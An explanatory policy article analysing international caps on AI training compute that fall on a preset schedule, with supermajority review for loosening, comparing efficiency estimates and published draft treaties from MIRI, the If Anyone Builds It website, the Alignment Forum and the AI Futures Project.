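# AI training-compute caps that fall by default, with expert review that tightens more easily than it loosens

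## Why would a cap on training compute need to fall?

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train any single AI model. No international compute cap is in force, though several groups have proposed one. In one design, the cap falls on a preset schedule unless a panel of reviewers intervenes. The panel can speed up the fall by an ordinary vote, but it needs a supermajority, such as two thirds or three quarters, to slow, stop or reverse it.

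Most legal limits stay the same until someone changes them. The argument for a compute cap that falls by default is that developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models every year.

### What a cap would count

An AI model is a program built around a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During a training run, computers feed the program enormous quantities of text or other data, compare its predictions with the actual data, and repeatedly adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measure a total, while FLOP per second measure the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal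 article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars and would take sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips two years, according to *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year and have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

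Caps on training compute have been proposed but not enacted. The EU's AI Act allows developers to train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, but requires them to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found four that name a figure above which training would be illegal. The highest figure, 10^27 FLOP, is a thousand times the lowest, 10^24.

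### Why count arithmetic at all?

The proposers worry about what a model can do, including whether it could help build a biological weapon or take over AI research itself. MIRI would rather limit capability directly, but nobody knows what a model can do until after its training, when it may be too late to contain it. A developer can, however, estimate the training FLOP before the run begins.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add that outsiders can verify how much compute was used, perhaps without seeing trade secrets. They also say that compute tracks cost, so a rule based on it applies to the richest developers. Compute also tracks capability fairly well. Researchers have found scaling laws, regularities in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow together.

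But prediction error is a technical measure that is only loosely linked to useful or dangerous skills. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic, then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Developers can also improve a model after the main run with little extra compute. They can fine-tune it on specialised data, typically using less than 1% of the original compute, or let it calculate for longer over each question. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats all of these as ways for capability to grow without a matching increase in the FLOP that a threshold counts.

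Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models of the day for scrutiny. They advise against using them to track a fixed level of capability over time, because efficiency gains make that increasingly difficult. A cap meant to keep some dangerous capability out of reach has to track a fixed level, so it faces this difficulty.

### The same FLOP buys more each year

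Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. A better network design counts, and so does a cleaner set of training texts. To put hardware use and know-how on one scale, researchers speak of effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as the training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency improves by a constant factor g each year, then t years after a chosen base year

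effective compute = FLOP × g^t.

Suppose g = 3 and the cap stays fixed at 10^25 FLOP. After three years, efficiency has grown by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so a run at the cap achieves what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Without any change to the treaty, the cap has gone from a tenth of that level to the equivalent of nearly three times that level.

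Holding effective compute constant means dividing the legal cap each year by g, the annual growth factor in algorithmic efficiency. If g is 3, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10^24, then 1.1 × 10^24, then 3.7 × 10^23. The cap can't keep falling indefinitely. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that as compute requirements shrink, dangerous models come within reach of small clusters of chips that inspectors don't monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model, regulating AI by compute would probably be infeasible at any threshold.

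### How large is g?

For a long time, the standard estimate was that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold each year. It comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved roughly every eight months. Policy papers adopted the estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, used it to calculate that a model requiring 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would require about 1,000 in 2024.

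The figure is now best treated as historical. It covers only pre-training, the first and (at the time) by far the largest stage of a training run, and only the period before developers began training models to reason at length. Ho has since conceded in a piece for Epoch AI that the statistical analysis assumed every laboratory's methods were equally good, which is plainly false and could have thrown the estimate off by a large factor.

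Several newer estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of capability. They used three families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when the training recipe stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement to efficiency. Their central estimate is that efficiency grows 6× a year, with a range from 1× to 50×. A variant that follows the most efficient models, instead of the most capable, gives 9×. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the LLaMA families, one of which implies 4× a year and another 20×.

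MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher estimate. For each of several test scores, it finds the least training compute any model had needed to reach that score, and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16× a year and a weighted average was nearly 60×, though the author expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that a method cannot be reliable if its results for single score levels range from about 2× to almost 30,000×. This is a good objection, but the same critic agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress.

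Epoch AI's February 2026 review of the evidence found error bars from 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's best guess in the review is 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, but Ho says that guess might change from one day to the next.

Some estimates are low. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. With the data and model size held fixed, efficiency rose about 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.2× after roughly adjusting for better data and better use of it. The newest synthesis, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pools four estimates to get roughly 2.5× a year, with a range of about 1.5× to 7.5×. Half the weight in that pool goes to the falling cost of running models, which is more relevant to Tadepalli's question about automated research than to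 a limit on training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had put the rate of that decline at around 3×.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central g | What a fixed cap of 10^25 FLOP is worth after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small models, fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Tadepalli | Four estimates, half weight on running costs | 2.5 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| The 2024 figure | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
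| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, many tests | 6 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 | 10^28 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to match an earlier score | 20 | 8 × 10^28 |

The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to each central estimate. Over three years, the fixed cap loosens about fourfold under the lowest estimate and 8,000-fold under the highest, so if treaty drafters guess g badly, the cap will soon be far from where they meant it to be.

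The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI estimates catch-up, meaning how soon a model trained with less compute can match a capability level that a model trained with more has already reached. The rules of Gundlach's contest exclude better data and larger models. Catch-up is arguably more relevant to a cap, since a regulator cares how little compute is enough to reach a dangerous level and hardly cares by what method. That favours the higher figures. But catch-up is quick partly because models trained with less compute learn from the outputs of those trained with more. If a cap prevents anyone from training a stronger model to learn from, that source of progress should end once the permitted models match the best that existed before.

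### Would progress continue under a cap?

All these rates come from a period in which developers kept building bigger models, and the formula assumes that an improvement helps equally at every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed well-known improvements from a small model, one at a time and then together, and found that the whole set had raised training efficiency by a factor of less than ten. Most of the gain that they could account for up to 2023 came from two changes whose benefit depends on scale. One was the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage was about 6× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at thirty times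 that much compute, by Epoch AI's reading.

If the pattern holds for large runs, g would slow once compute stopped growing, and a falling cap would push developers back to smaller runs, where the best methods help less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme version in which capability eventually stagnates at fixed compute. In that case, a cap would hardly need to fall. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the estimates for 10^23 extrapolate across five orders of magnitude.

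Other evidence suggests that progress would continue under a cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations, examined how many would have been possible under various caps, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Epoch AI observed that models had recently improved considerably without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely cause.

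AI systems that do AI research could also push g up. The public record did not yet show this in August 2026, according to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from the evaluation nonprofit METR. Records in two open contests for fast training, both of which included AI-made entries, showed no clear change of pace. METR thought it quite plausible that laboratories were making faster gains and keeping them private.

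The evidence that training is becoming more efficient is much stronger than the evidence on how fast this is happening. Even if efficiency improves by 1.6× a year, the effective compute allowed under a fixed cap doubles about every eighteen months. At 10× a year, it doubles in less than four months.

### A schedule or a review

Few writers on compute caps defend one that never changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

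A treaty can schedule cuts to the cap, for example dividing it by three every January. The cap then falls without anyone having to meet or agree, and developers know years ahead what they will be allowed to do. But the drafters must guess the rate of progress, g, in advance, and the schedule doesn't adjust to later discoveries. The cap would fall at the same pace even if progress stopped or sped up tenfold.

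The more popular alternative is for the treaty to leave the cap to case-by-case review. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends giving regulators the power to revise thresholds quickly, Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews supported by expert groups, and MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let the treaty body adjust its limits as it learns. Reviewers can respond to evidence, but they can also stall because they disagree or because some of their governments gain from delay. In the meantime, the legal cap stays the same while its effective value grows by a factor of g each year.

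Combining automatic cuts with expert review makes up for the weakness of each. The cuts go ahead when the reviewers cannot agree, and the reviewers can change the cuts when the evidence warrants it. How easily reviewers should be able to change the cuts, and whether raising the cap should be as easy as lowering it, are separate choices.

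## How does the combined rule work?

No published draft treaty contains the combined rule in full. A model clause, with round numbers, might run as follows:

1. The starting cap is 10^25 FLOP for any single training run.
2. Every 1 January, the cap falls to a third of its previous level.
3. The review body meets each autumn to consider the next fall, and its chair can call extra sessions.
4. More than half of the members can tighten the cap, which means lowering it faster than scheduled.
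5. Two thirds of the members can hold the cap, slow its fall or raise it.
6. If no proposal wins enough votes, the scheduled fall goes ahead.
7. The cap stops falling at a floor of 10^22 FLOP.

On a body of fifteen members, tightening the cap takes eight votes, while holding or loosening it takes ten. If nine members want to skip the next fall, the cap falls anyway, because even though they are a majority, they are one vote short. The cap also falls if the body decides nothing. The EU's 10^25 threshold instead stays the same unless it is changed, as is usual. It dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update it but had not received a commitment.

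After t years, the cap in the model clause is

cap = 10^25 / (3^t × k),

where k is the product of any extra cuts that the body has voted for, and equals 1 if there are none. Left alone, the cap falls to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. Suppose the reviewers then find that training has become efficient faster than the drafters assumed, and eight of them vote for an immediate threefold cut. The cap drops to 3.7 × 10^23 and k becomes 3. The schedule resumes from there and reaches 1.4 × 10^22 in year five. Without the cut, it would have reached 4.1 × 10^22. If the same eight members change their minds a month later, they need two more votes to reverse what they did.

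A one-off cut lowers the cap but doesn't change how fast it falls each year. Suppose efficiency is growing tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, rather than threefold. By year two, a run at the scheduled cap of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to 100 times as much compute in starting-year terms, or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That is eleven times what the drafters intended. The threefold cut reduces this to 3.7 times. But efficiency would still grow tenfold each year while the cap fell threefold, so the excess would more than triple every year. The reviewers would also need to change the yearly factor.

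Raising that factor from three to ten has a much larger effect than a single cut, because the factor applies again every January. From 3.7 × 10^23, the cap would reach the floor in about nineteen months. A drafter may therefore want to limit how far an ordinary majority can tighten the rule at one meeting. Without a limit, eight members could lower the cap straight to the floor.

### Does holding the cap count as loosening?

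The rule only works if holding the cap at its current level requires the same supermajority as raising it. Algorithmic progress lets developers train more capable models with the same compute, so a hold loosens the limit in practice. A delegate could argue that a hold should need only an ordinary vote because it leaves the number in the treaty unchanged. But under that rule, eight members could hold the cap every year, and the supermajority for raising it would hardly matter.

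If efficiency stopped improving, however, a hold would keep the permitted capability constant, and the scheduled fall would be a real tightening that nobody had voted for. A drafter could try to allow for this by counting a vote as loosening only if it let effective compute grow. But members would then have to agree on the rate of progress before they knew how many votes they needed, and central estimates of that rate range from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 20 a year. Anyone who wanted a hold would also have a reason to insist that progress had stalled.

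It's simpler to measure against the schedule. A decision loosens the cap if it leaves the cap higher, on any future date, than it would have been without the decision. Checking every future date matters for packages that tighten the cap at first and loosen it later. Suppose that in year two some members propose a threefold cut followed by a freeze until the end of year five. The cap drops at once to 3.7 × 10^23, which the old schedule would have reached in year three anyway. By year five, the frozen cap is nine times higher than the schedule would have made it, so the package counts as a loosening and needs ten votes.

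### What a cut or a hold does to later years

In the worked example, the early cut lowers the cap in every later year by a factor of three. A treaty could instead count the early cut as next January's cut. The cap would then stay at 3.7 × 10^23 through year three and rejoin the original schedule, so the vote would make only one year stricter.

Holds raise the same question. If ten members cancel the fall due in year three, the schedule could resume from the held level, which would leave every later cap three times as high as originally scheduled. Or the cap could return to its original path the following January, which would require a ninefold drop in one day.

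| Year | No votes | Cut in year two, later path moves | Cut in year two, next fall taken early | Hold in year three, later path moves | Hold in year three, then catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
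| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 |

Whether a decision should shift the whole path or only change the timing of one cut depends on why the body acted. If the reviewers have learned that training is more efficient than they thought, the caps for all later years are too high as well, and the whole path should move down. If they are reacting to an alarming report that they haven't yet checked, bringing one cut forward gives them a year to check it. Good evidence that progress has slowed justifies a permanently higher path, but a hold to let inspectors catch up does not. The treaty could require each decision to state which kind it is, and apply the lower path if it doesn't.

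After three years of holds, the cap would have to fall 81-fold in one January to catch up with the schedule. Developers would have built their plans around the held level and would press hard for a fourth year of holds. A treaty could spread the catch-up over several years, but the cap would be higher in the meantime.

A hold also needs an end date. If it lapses after one year, its supporters need ten votes every autumn to renew it. If it is open-ended, they need ten votes only once, and restarting the fall then takes eight. If seven members vote to restart it, seven vote against and one abstains, the cap stays where it is. An open-ended hold therefore turns the falling cap back into a fixed one. A hold voted for year three and still in force in year five would leave the cap at 1.1 × 10^24, or 27 times the scheduled level.

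Lawmakers sometimes set an end date when they delay a rule. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The duties will apply on those dates without another vote, unless lawmakers change the dates again.

### Exemptions

The cap applies to each training run separately, so a developer needs only one exemption to build a model far above it. Some exemptions are hard to object to. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, mentions training runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and would let some of them exceed its limit of 10^24 FLOP. The treaty's technical body would grant the exemptions, but any member of a council, initially the United States and China, could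 veto them.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text on the If Anyone Builds It website, requires a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council to grant an exemption, but only a simple majority to change the limit itself. So eight members who failed to win an exemption for one medical project could instead raise the limit for everyone. The combined rule has the opposite weakness. If granting an exemption takes fewer votes than raising the cap, members who can't raise the cap will ask for exemptions.

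The way a treaty counts votes can also make the cap easier to loosen. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets the council do business when two thirds of its fifteen members, or ten, are present. If the combined rule copied this quorum and required two thirds of those present to loosen the cap, seven members could do it when only ten attended, one fewer than a majority of the full council. Requiring two thirds of all members, present or not, avoids this problem.

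Models that already exist need their own rule, since a developer can train an old model further. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, and many were free to download. MIRI's draft agreement therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on the further training of models that predate it. Both limits have to fall together. If only the main cap followed the falling schedule, it would drop below the separate limit after a little over four years, and developers could then lawfully use more compute to extend an old, powerful model than to train a new one.

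A proportional allowance for old models would do more damage. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That test is a sensible way to assign regulatory duties, but in a treaty with a falling cap it would let a developer add 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to a 10^25 model in year five, when the cap on new models would be about eighty times lower.

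Training runs also last for months, so some will be under way when the cap falls. If each run is held to the limit in force when it starts, developers will hurry to begin in December, and a run that never formally ends could keep its old limit for years. If each run is held to the limit in force when it finishes, a surprise vote can make a half-finished run illegal. A reasonable compromise is to let each run keep its starting limit for a fixed number of months.

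### Changing how FLOP are counted

A treaty can also loosen a cap by changing what counts towards it, even if the number stays the same. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what developers must count when they compare a model with the AI Act's thresholds. If they train on private synthetic data, meaning data generated by another AI model, they must count the compute used to generate it, including for samples they discarded. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Counting only the ten would cut that part of the total by about nine tenths.

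The guidelines let developers leave out the large parent model's training compute when counting a distillation run. In year five of the worked example, the cap is 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP, but some developers still own models that took 10^25 FLOP to train before the treaty. Under this exemption, anyone could distil from those models as long as the new run stayed under the cap. Counting the parent's compute would prohibit this, so the choice of counting rule in an annex could matter more than several years of scheduled cuts.

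Smaller choices matter too:

- The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the length of the numbers involved. MIRI's draft agreement counts either the total operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. If a review body kept only the 16-bit equivalent, and counted an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, developers who train in 8-bit arithmetic would see their cap double. That would undo more than seven months of the scheduled fall.
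- The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. When the cap falls threefold a year, a 30% overshoot is worth nearly three months.

The EU's procedure shows how a compute threshold can be harder to change than the rules for what counts toward it. To change the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission has to adopt a delegated act, a formal legal instrument under the AI Act. But it can amend or withdraw its guidelines on what to count whenever it sees a need. In a treaty with the same division, a ten-vote requirement would protect the cap's number, but an official could still change how much training the cap allows by rewriting the guidelines.

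One test would catch most of these cases, including holds, exemptions and counting rules: a decision needs the supermajority if it would permit any training run that the existing rules and schedule forbid. Correcting an honest mistake in the counting method would then also take ten votes if the correction permitted any such run, though reviewers could soften this by lowering the cap in the same decision. An independent legal officer or a tribunal would have to apply the test, because if the body decided by ordinary vote whether its own decisions count as loosening, eight members could declare that they don't.

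### Where the fall has to stop

The floor is the level below which inspectors could no longer enforce the cap or it would start to restrict ordinary computing. The model clause sets the floor at 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft agreement begins to require approval for training runs. MIRI chose that figure so that hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross it by accident.

The same draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed, a cluster of that size would take two years to exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but only 7.3 days to exceed a cap of 10^22 FLOP.

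A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls threefold a year reaches 10^22 after log 100 / log 3 = 4.2 years. The worked example starts ten times higher, so its cap takes 6.3 years to reach 10^22, or 5.3 with the early cut. The safety margin shrinks well before then. Without the early cut, 16 H100s would need about 2.2 years to reach the year-two cap, nine months to reach the year-three cap, three months for year four and one month for year five.

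Those figures assume that nobody has more than 16 unmonitored chips. In its draft agreement, MIRI expects inspectors to find a cluster of 100,000 chips easily and one of 10,000 fairly easily. It is unsure about clusters of 1,000 and thinks those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that the 16-chip limit probably can't be monitored reliably.

*How to Catch a GPU* explains why larger data centres are easier to detect. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those on a hotel or supermarket. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

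MIRI calculates that 10,000 hidden H100s could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in twelve days, so a large secret cluster could violate even the starting cap. As the cap falls, violations could happen in more places. In year four, a hundred chips in a container could exceed the limit in about two weeks.

The right floor therefore depends heavily on how complete the register of chips is. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring chips whose location inspectors already know should both remain more effective at low limits than searching for hidden sites. If nearly every chip is on the register when the treaty starts, the cap can fall further before it becomes unenforceable.

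The floor is meant to limit what members can do by vote, so the treaty must also protect it from being changed too easily. Raising the floor loosens the cap and therefore needs ten votes. If eight were enough, members could cite struggling inspectors in year two and lift the floor from 10^22 to 10^24, and the cap would stop falling almost at once. Lowering the floor would tighten the cap, but without better inspections the body couldn't enforce the stricter limit.

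### What happens once the cap reaches the floor?

Once the cap reaches its floor, the schedule stops lowering it. If the review body then can't agree, the cap stays fixed but loosens in practice, which the schedule was supposed to prevent.

The reviewers would also know less as the cap falls. In MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, partly to learn whether methods are still improving. A falling cap narrows that range, and once the cap reaches 10^22, no legal run is monitored. Unless inspectors also monitor some smaller runs, the review body will lose its best evidence on whether to act just when the automatic cuts end.

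One response is to shrink the clusters allowed outside monitored facilities. MIRI's draft agreement suggests that the limit might have to fall from 16 H100s to eight, which would lengthen the time needed to reach 10^22 FLOP from one week to two. Restoring the original two-year wait would take a hundredfold reduction, to about a sixth of one chip. Such a rule would probably cover powerful consumer graphics cards. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to train one large model across many small sites. Barnett also suggests asking internet providers to look for the data traffic that such training produces, but expects that capable adversaries might hide it.

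Governments could also try to slow algorithmic progress. MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose training more efficient, and would let monitored runs use only approved techniques. Its drafters dislike restricting research but see no alternative, and Barnett thinks some restriction of this kind would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. If such a restriction worked, the cap could fall more slowly and might never need to reach the floor. But monitoring what researchers are thinking about is harder than counting chips, and AI systems that can do the research themselves would make it harder still.

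In the online discussion of MIRI's thresholds, one commenter thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough to build superintelligence, which is an amount a single H100 can perform in 27 hours, and argued for plans that don't depend on enforcing such a low limit. If a dangerous model could be trained with that little compute, governments would have to control running models as well as training them. Barnett considers running models substantially harder to control, because a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few.

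## Which published proposals come close to it?

The published proposal closest to the combined rule is a short set of rules posted on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work. Under those rules, a board of experts can vote to lower the compute limits but not to raise them. Unless the board acts, however, the limits rise a little every day, whereas under the combined rule they fall by default.

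In 2023, before any of the detailed drafts appeared, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years to offset more efficient algorithms. He later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the draft treaty on the book's website has no such schedule. Its cap stays at 10^24 FLOP until someone changes it, as does the cap in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The main provision of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti co-wrote, is also a ban on systems above a compute cap.

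The plans published in 2026 mostly limit something other than training FLOP. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the nonprofit AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would have the United States and China agree on which AI capabilities to allow and when. The group's shorter *How to pace the US frontier* suggests rules that the US government could impose alone.

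None of these texts pairs a cap that falls on a schedule with a supermajority for loosening it.

| Proposal | What the limit does by default | Who may tighten | Who may loosen | What deadlock produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rule, as in the model clause | Falls to a third every January | 8 of 15 reviewers | 10 of 15 reviewers | The scheduled fall |
| Alignment Forum rules | Rises slightly every day | The expert board, by a vote | Nobody, for the general limit. For a single run, a supermajority of the board plus every party | The scheduled rise |
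| If Anyone Builds It | Stays at 10^24 FLOP | The Director-General for 30 days, then a council majority | The same | The earlier cap |
| MIRI's agreement | Stays at 10^24 FLOP | The Director-General for 30 days, then the US and China together | The same | The earlier cap |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | New training stops for a time, then permitted capabilities rise on an agreed schedule | The US and China together | The US and China together | During the pause, no training. Afterwards, disputed practices stay legal |
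| AI Futures Project, US rules | Companies may spend a fixed share of their compute on better models | The US government | The US government | The same share |

### A limit that rises a little every day

The Alignment Forum rules set two limits. Above the lower one, inspectors must watch the training run and can pause it if the model looks dangerous. Above the upper one, training is illegal by default. Both limits go up slightly every day. When someone discovers a more efficient way to train, the board can lower them through a process meant to be very fast but still legally formal. The rules don't specify how large a majority the board needs to lower the limits.

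Nobody can speed up the rise. To exceed the upper limit, a developer has to convince a supermajority of the board that the safety measures for that particular run are adequate, and then the representatives of all the parties have to agree. In this respect the forum rules are stricter than the combined rule, under which ten of the fifteen members can raise the cap for everyone and no single government can stop them.

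The rules don't give a rate for the daily rise either, but suppose the limits go up by 0.1% a day, which compounds to 44% a year. If training efficiency triples over the same year, the effective compute allowed grows 4.3-fold. The board would have to vote for a cut of that size every year to keep the permitted capability constant. After a threefold cut, the daily rise would return the limit to its old level in about three years without a vote.

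The stated reason for letting the limit rise is to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause ends. If a fixed cap disappears after several years, developers can immediately use all the chips and better methods that have accumulated in the meantime. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about international agreements, and calls the unused compute "dry tinder".

This is a serious objection to a falling cap, because the possible jump grows every year as the cap falls. If the treaty in the worked example collapsed in year five, a developer who still had the chips could immediately return to runs of 10^26 FLOP, about 2,400 times the previous day's legal limit.

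A drafter who prefers a falling cap could still use the daily step, but lower the cap each day instead of raising it. A cut of 0.3% a day would reduce the cap to about a third of its starting level over a year. Developers would then have no reason to rush to start their runs in December, because the cap would be only slightly lower a day later.

The forum rules also count compute unusually strictly. Developers must add up all the computation in a model's history since September 2021, including the computation used for any earlier model they started from and any model that may have generated some of the training data. A small model distilled from a parent that took 10^25 FLOP would therefore count as more than 10^25 FLOP itself, which closes the gap that the European Commission's guidelines leave open.

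Combined with a falling cap, this would ban even small fine-tuning runs on some models. In the worked example, the cap drops below 10^25 FLOP at the first January cut. From then on, nobody could lawfully fine-tune a post-2021 model that had already taken 10^25 FLOP to train. MIRI's agreement would still allow up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on such a model.

The rule would also be hard to apply literally now. A developer can skip the accounting only if the run uses nothing but random numbers and data that provably existed before September 2021. Recent web pages contain a lot of chatbot writing, so a developer who trains on them might have to count the training compute of every chatbot involved. A treaty that adopted this rule would need an exemption for small amounts of generated text, and someone would have to set the threshold.

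The rules for number formats are easier to copy. A 16-bit multiplication counts as 1.2 standard FLOP, an 8-bit one as 1.0 and a 4-bit one as 0.7, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic gets only a fifth more operations under the same cap.

### A council majority that can move the cap either way

The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would create an international agency with a fifteen-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and other countries would be elected to the remaining ten. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto.

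The agency's Director-General can change the compute thresholds immediately if inaction poses a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the council extends it. The council first tries to reach a consensus, and if it can't within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting.

Suppose researchers publish a method as valuable as the transformer. By the estimate in MIRI's agreement, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. The Director-General could lower the cap from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP on the same day. If the council then splits seven to seven, the cap goes back to 10^24 after a month. Under the combined rule, the next January cut would lower the cap by a factor of three even if the members never agreed, and they would need a majority only for the rest of the reduction.

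The thirty-day power would be a good addition to the combined rule because, under the model clause, nobody can lower the cap until the members have met and voted. Fifteen governments may take weeks to instruct their delegates, and a large training run can finish in that time.

The power should cover only cuts, but the draft refers to "time-sensitive changes" without limiting them to reductions. A Director-General could argue that a country outside the treaty is about to overtake its members, that a low cap is therefore the real security risk, and that the cap must rise for a month. A developer with 10,000 H100s ready could train a model ten times above the normal cap in twelve days, with more than two weeks to spare. Even if the council then refused to extend the change, the model would already exist.

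It is also unclear whether the Director-General could reissue the same thirty-day change when it lapses. If so, the Director-General might keep a cut in force for years without winning a council vote. Dismissing the Director-General takes two thirds of the council, so six of the fifteen members could prevent it.

For ordinary changes, the draft makes loosening the cap much easier than the combined rule would. When the minimum of ten members attend, six can raise the cap for the whole world, or fewer if some abstain.

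The treaty's members could later adopt half of the combined rule, the falling cap, fairly easily. Article XIV of the draft lets a council majority change definitions and methods of implementation, which presumably allows it to announce a series of yearly cuts. But the next majority could cancel those cuts just as easily.

To protect the schedule, the members would have to require a supermajority to cancel it. That changes a voting procedure, so it needs a formal amendment. A third of the member states must support considering an amendment, and a single state can then defeat it by voting no. A somewhat easier route is for the council to recommend the amendment, which then takes effect unless a state objects by letter within 90 days. Drafters who want one-way review should therefore put it in the treaty before anyone signs.

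The draft also schedules a conference of all members every three years to review how the treaty is working. If efficiency triples each year, a fixed cap will allow 27 times as much effective compute by the next conference. The council can act between conferences but isn't required to.

### Two governments with a veto each

MIRI's agreement keeps the Director-General and the thirty-day emergency changes. It replaces the fifteen-member council with one that initially has two members, the United States and China. The council can act only if both consent, so either can block a change.

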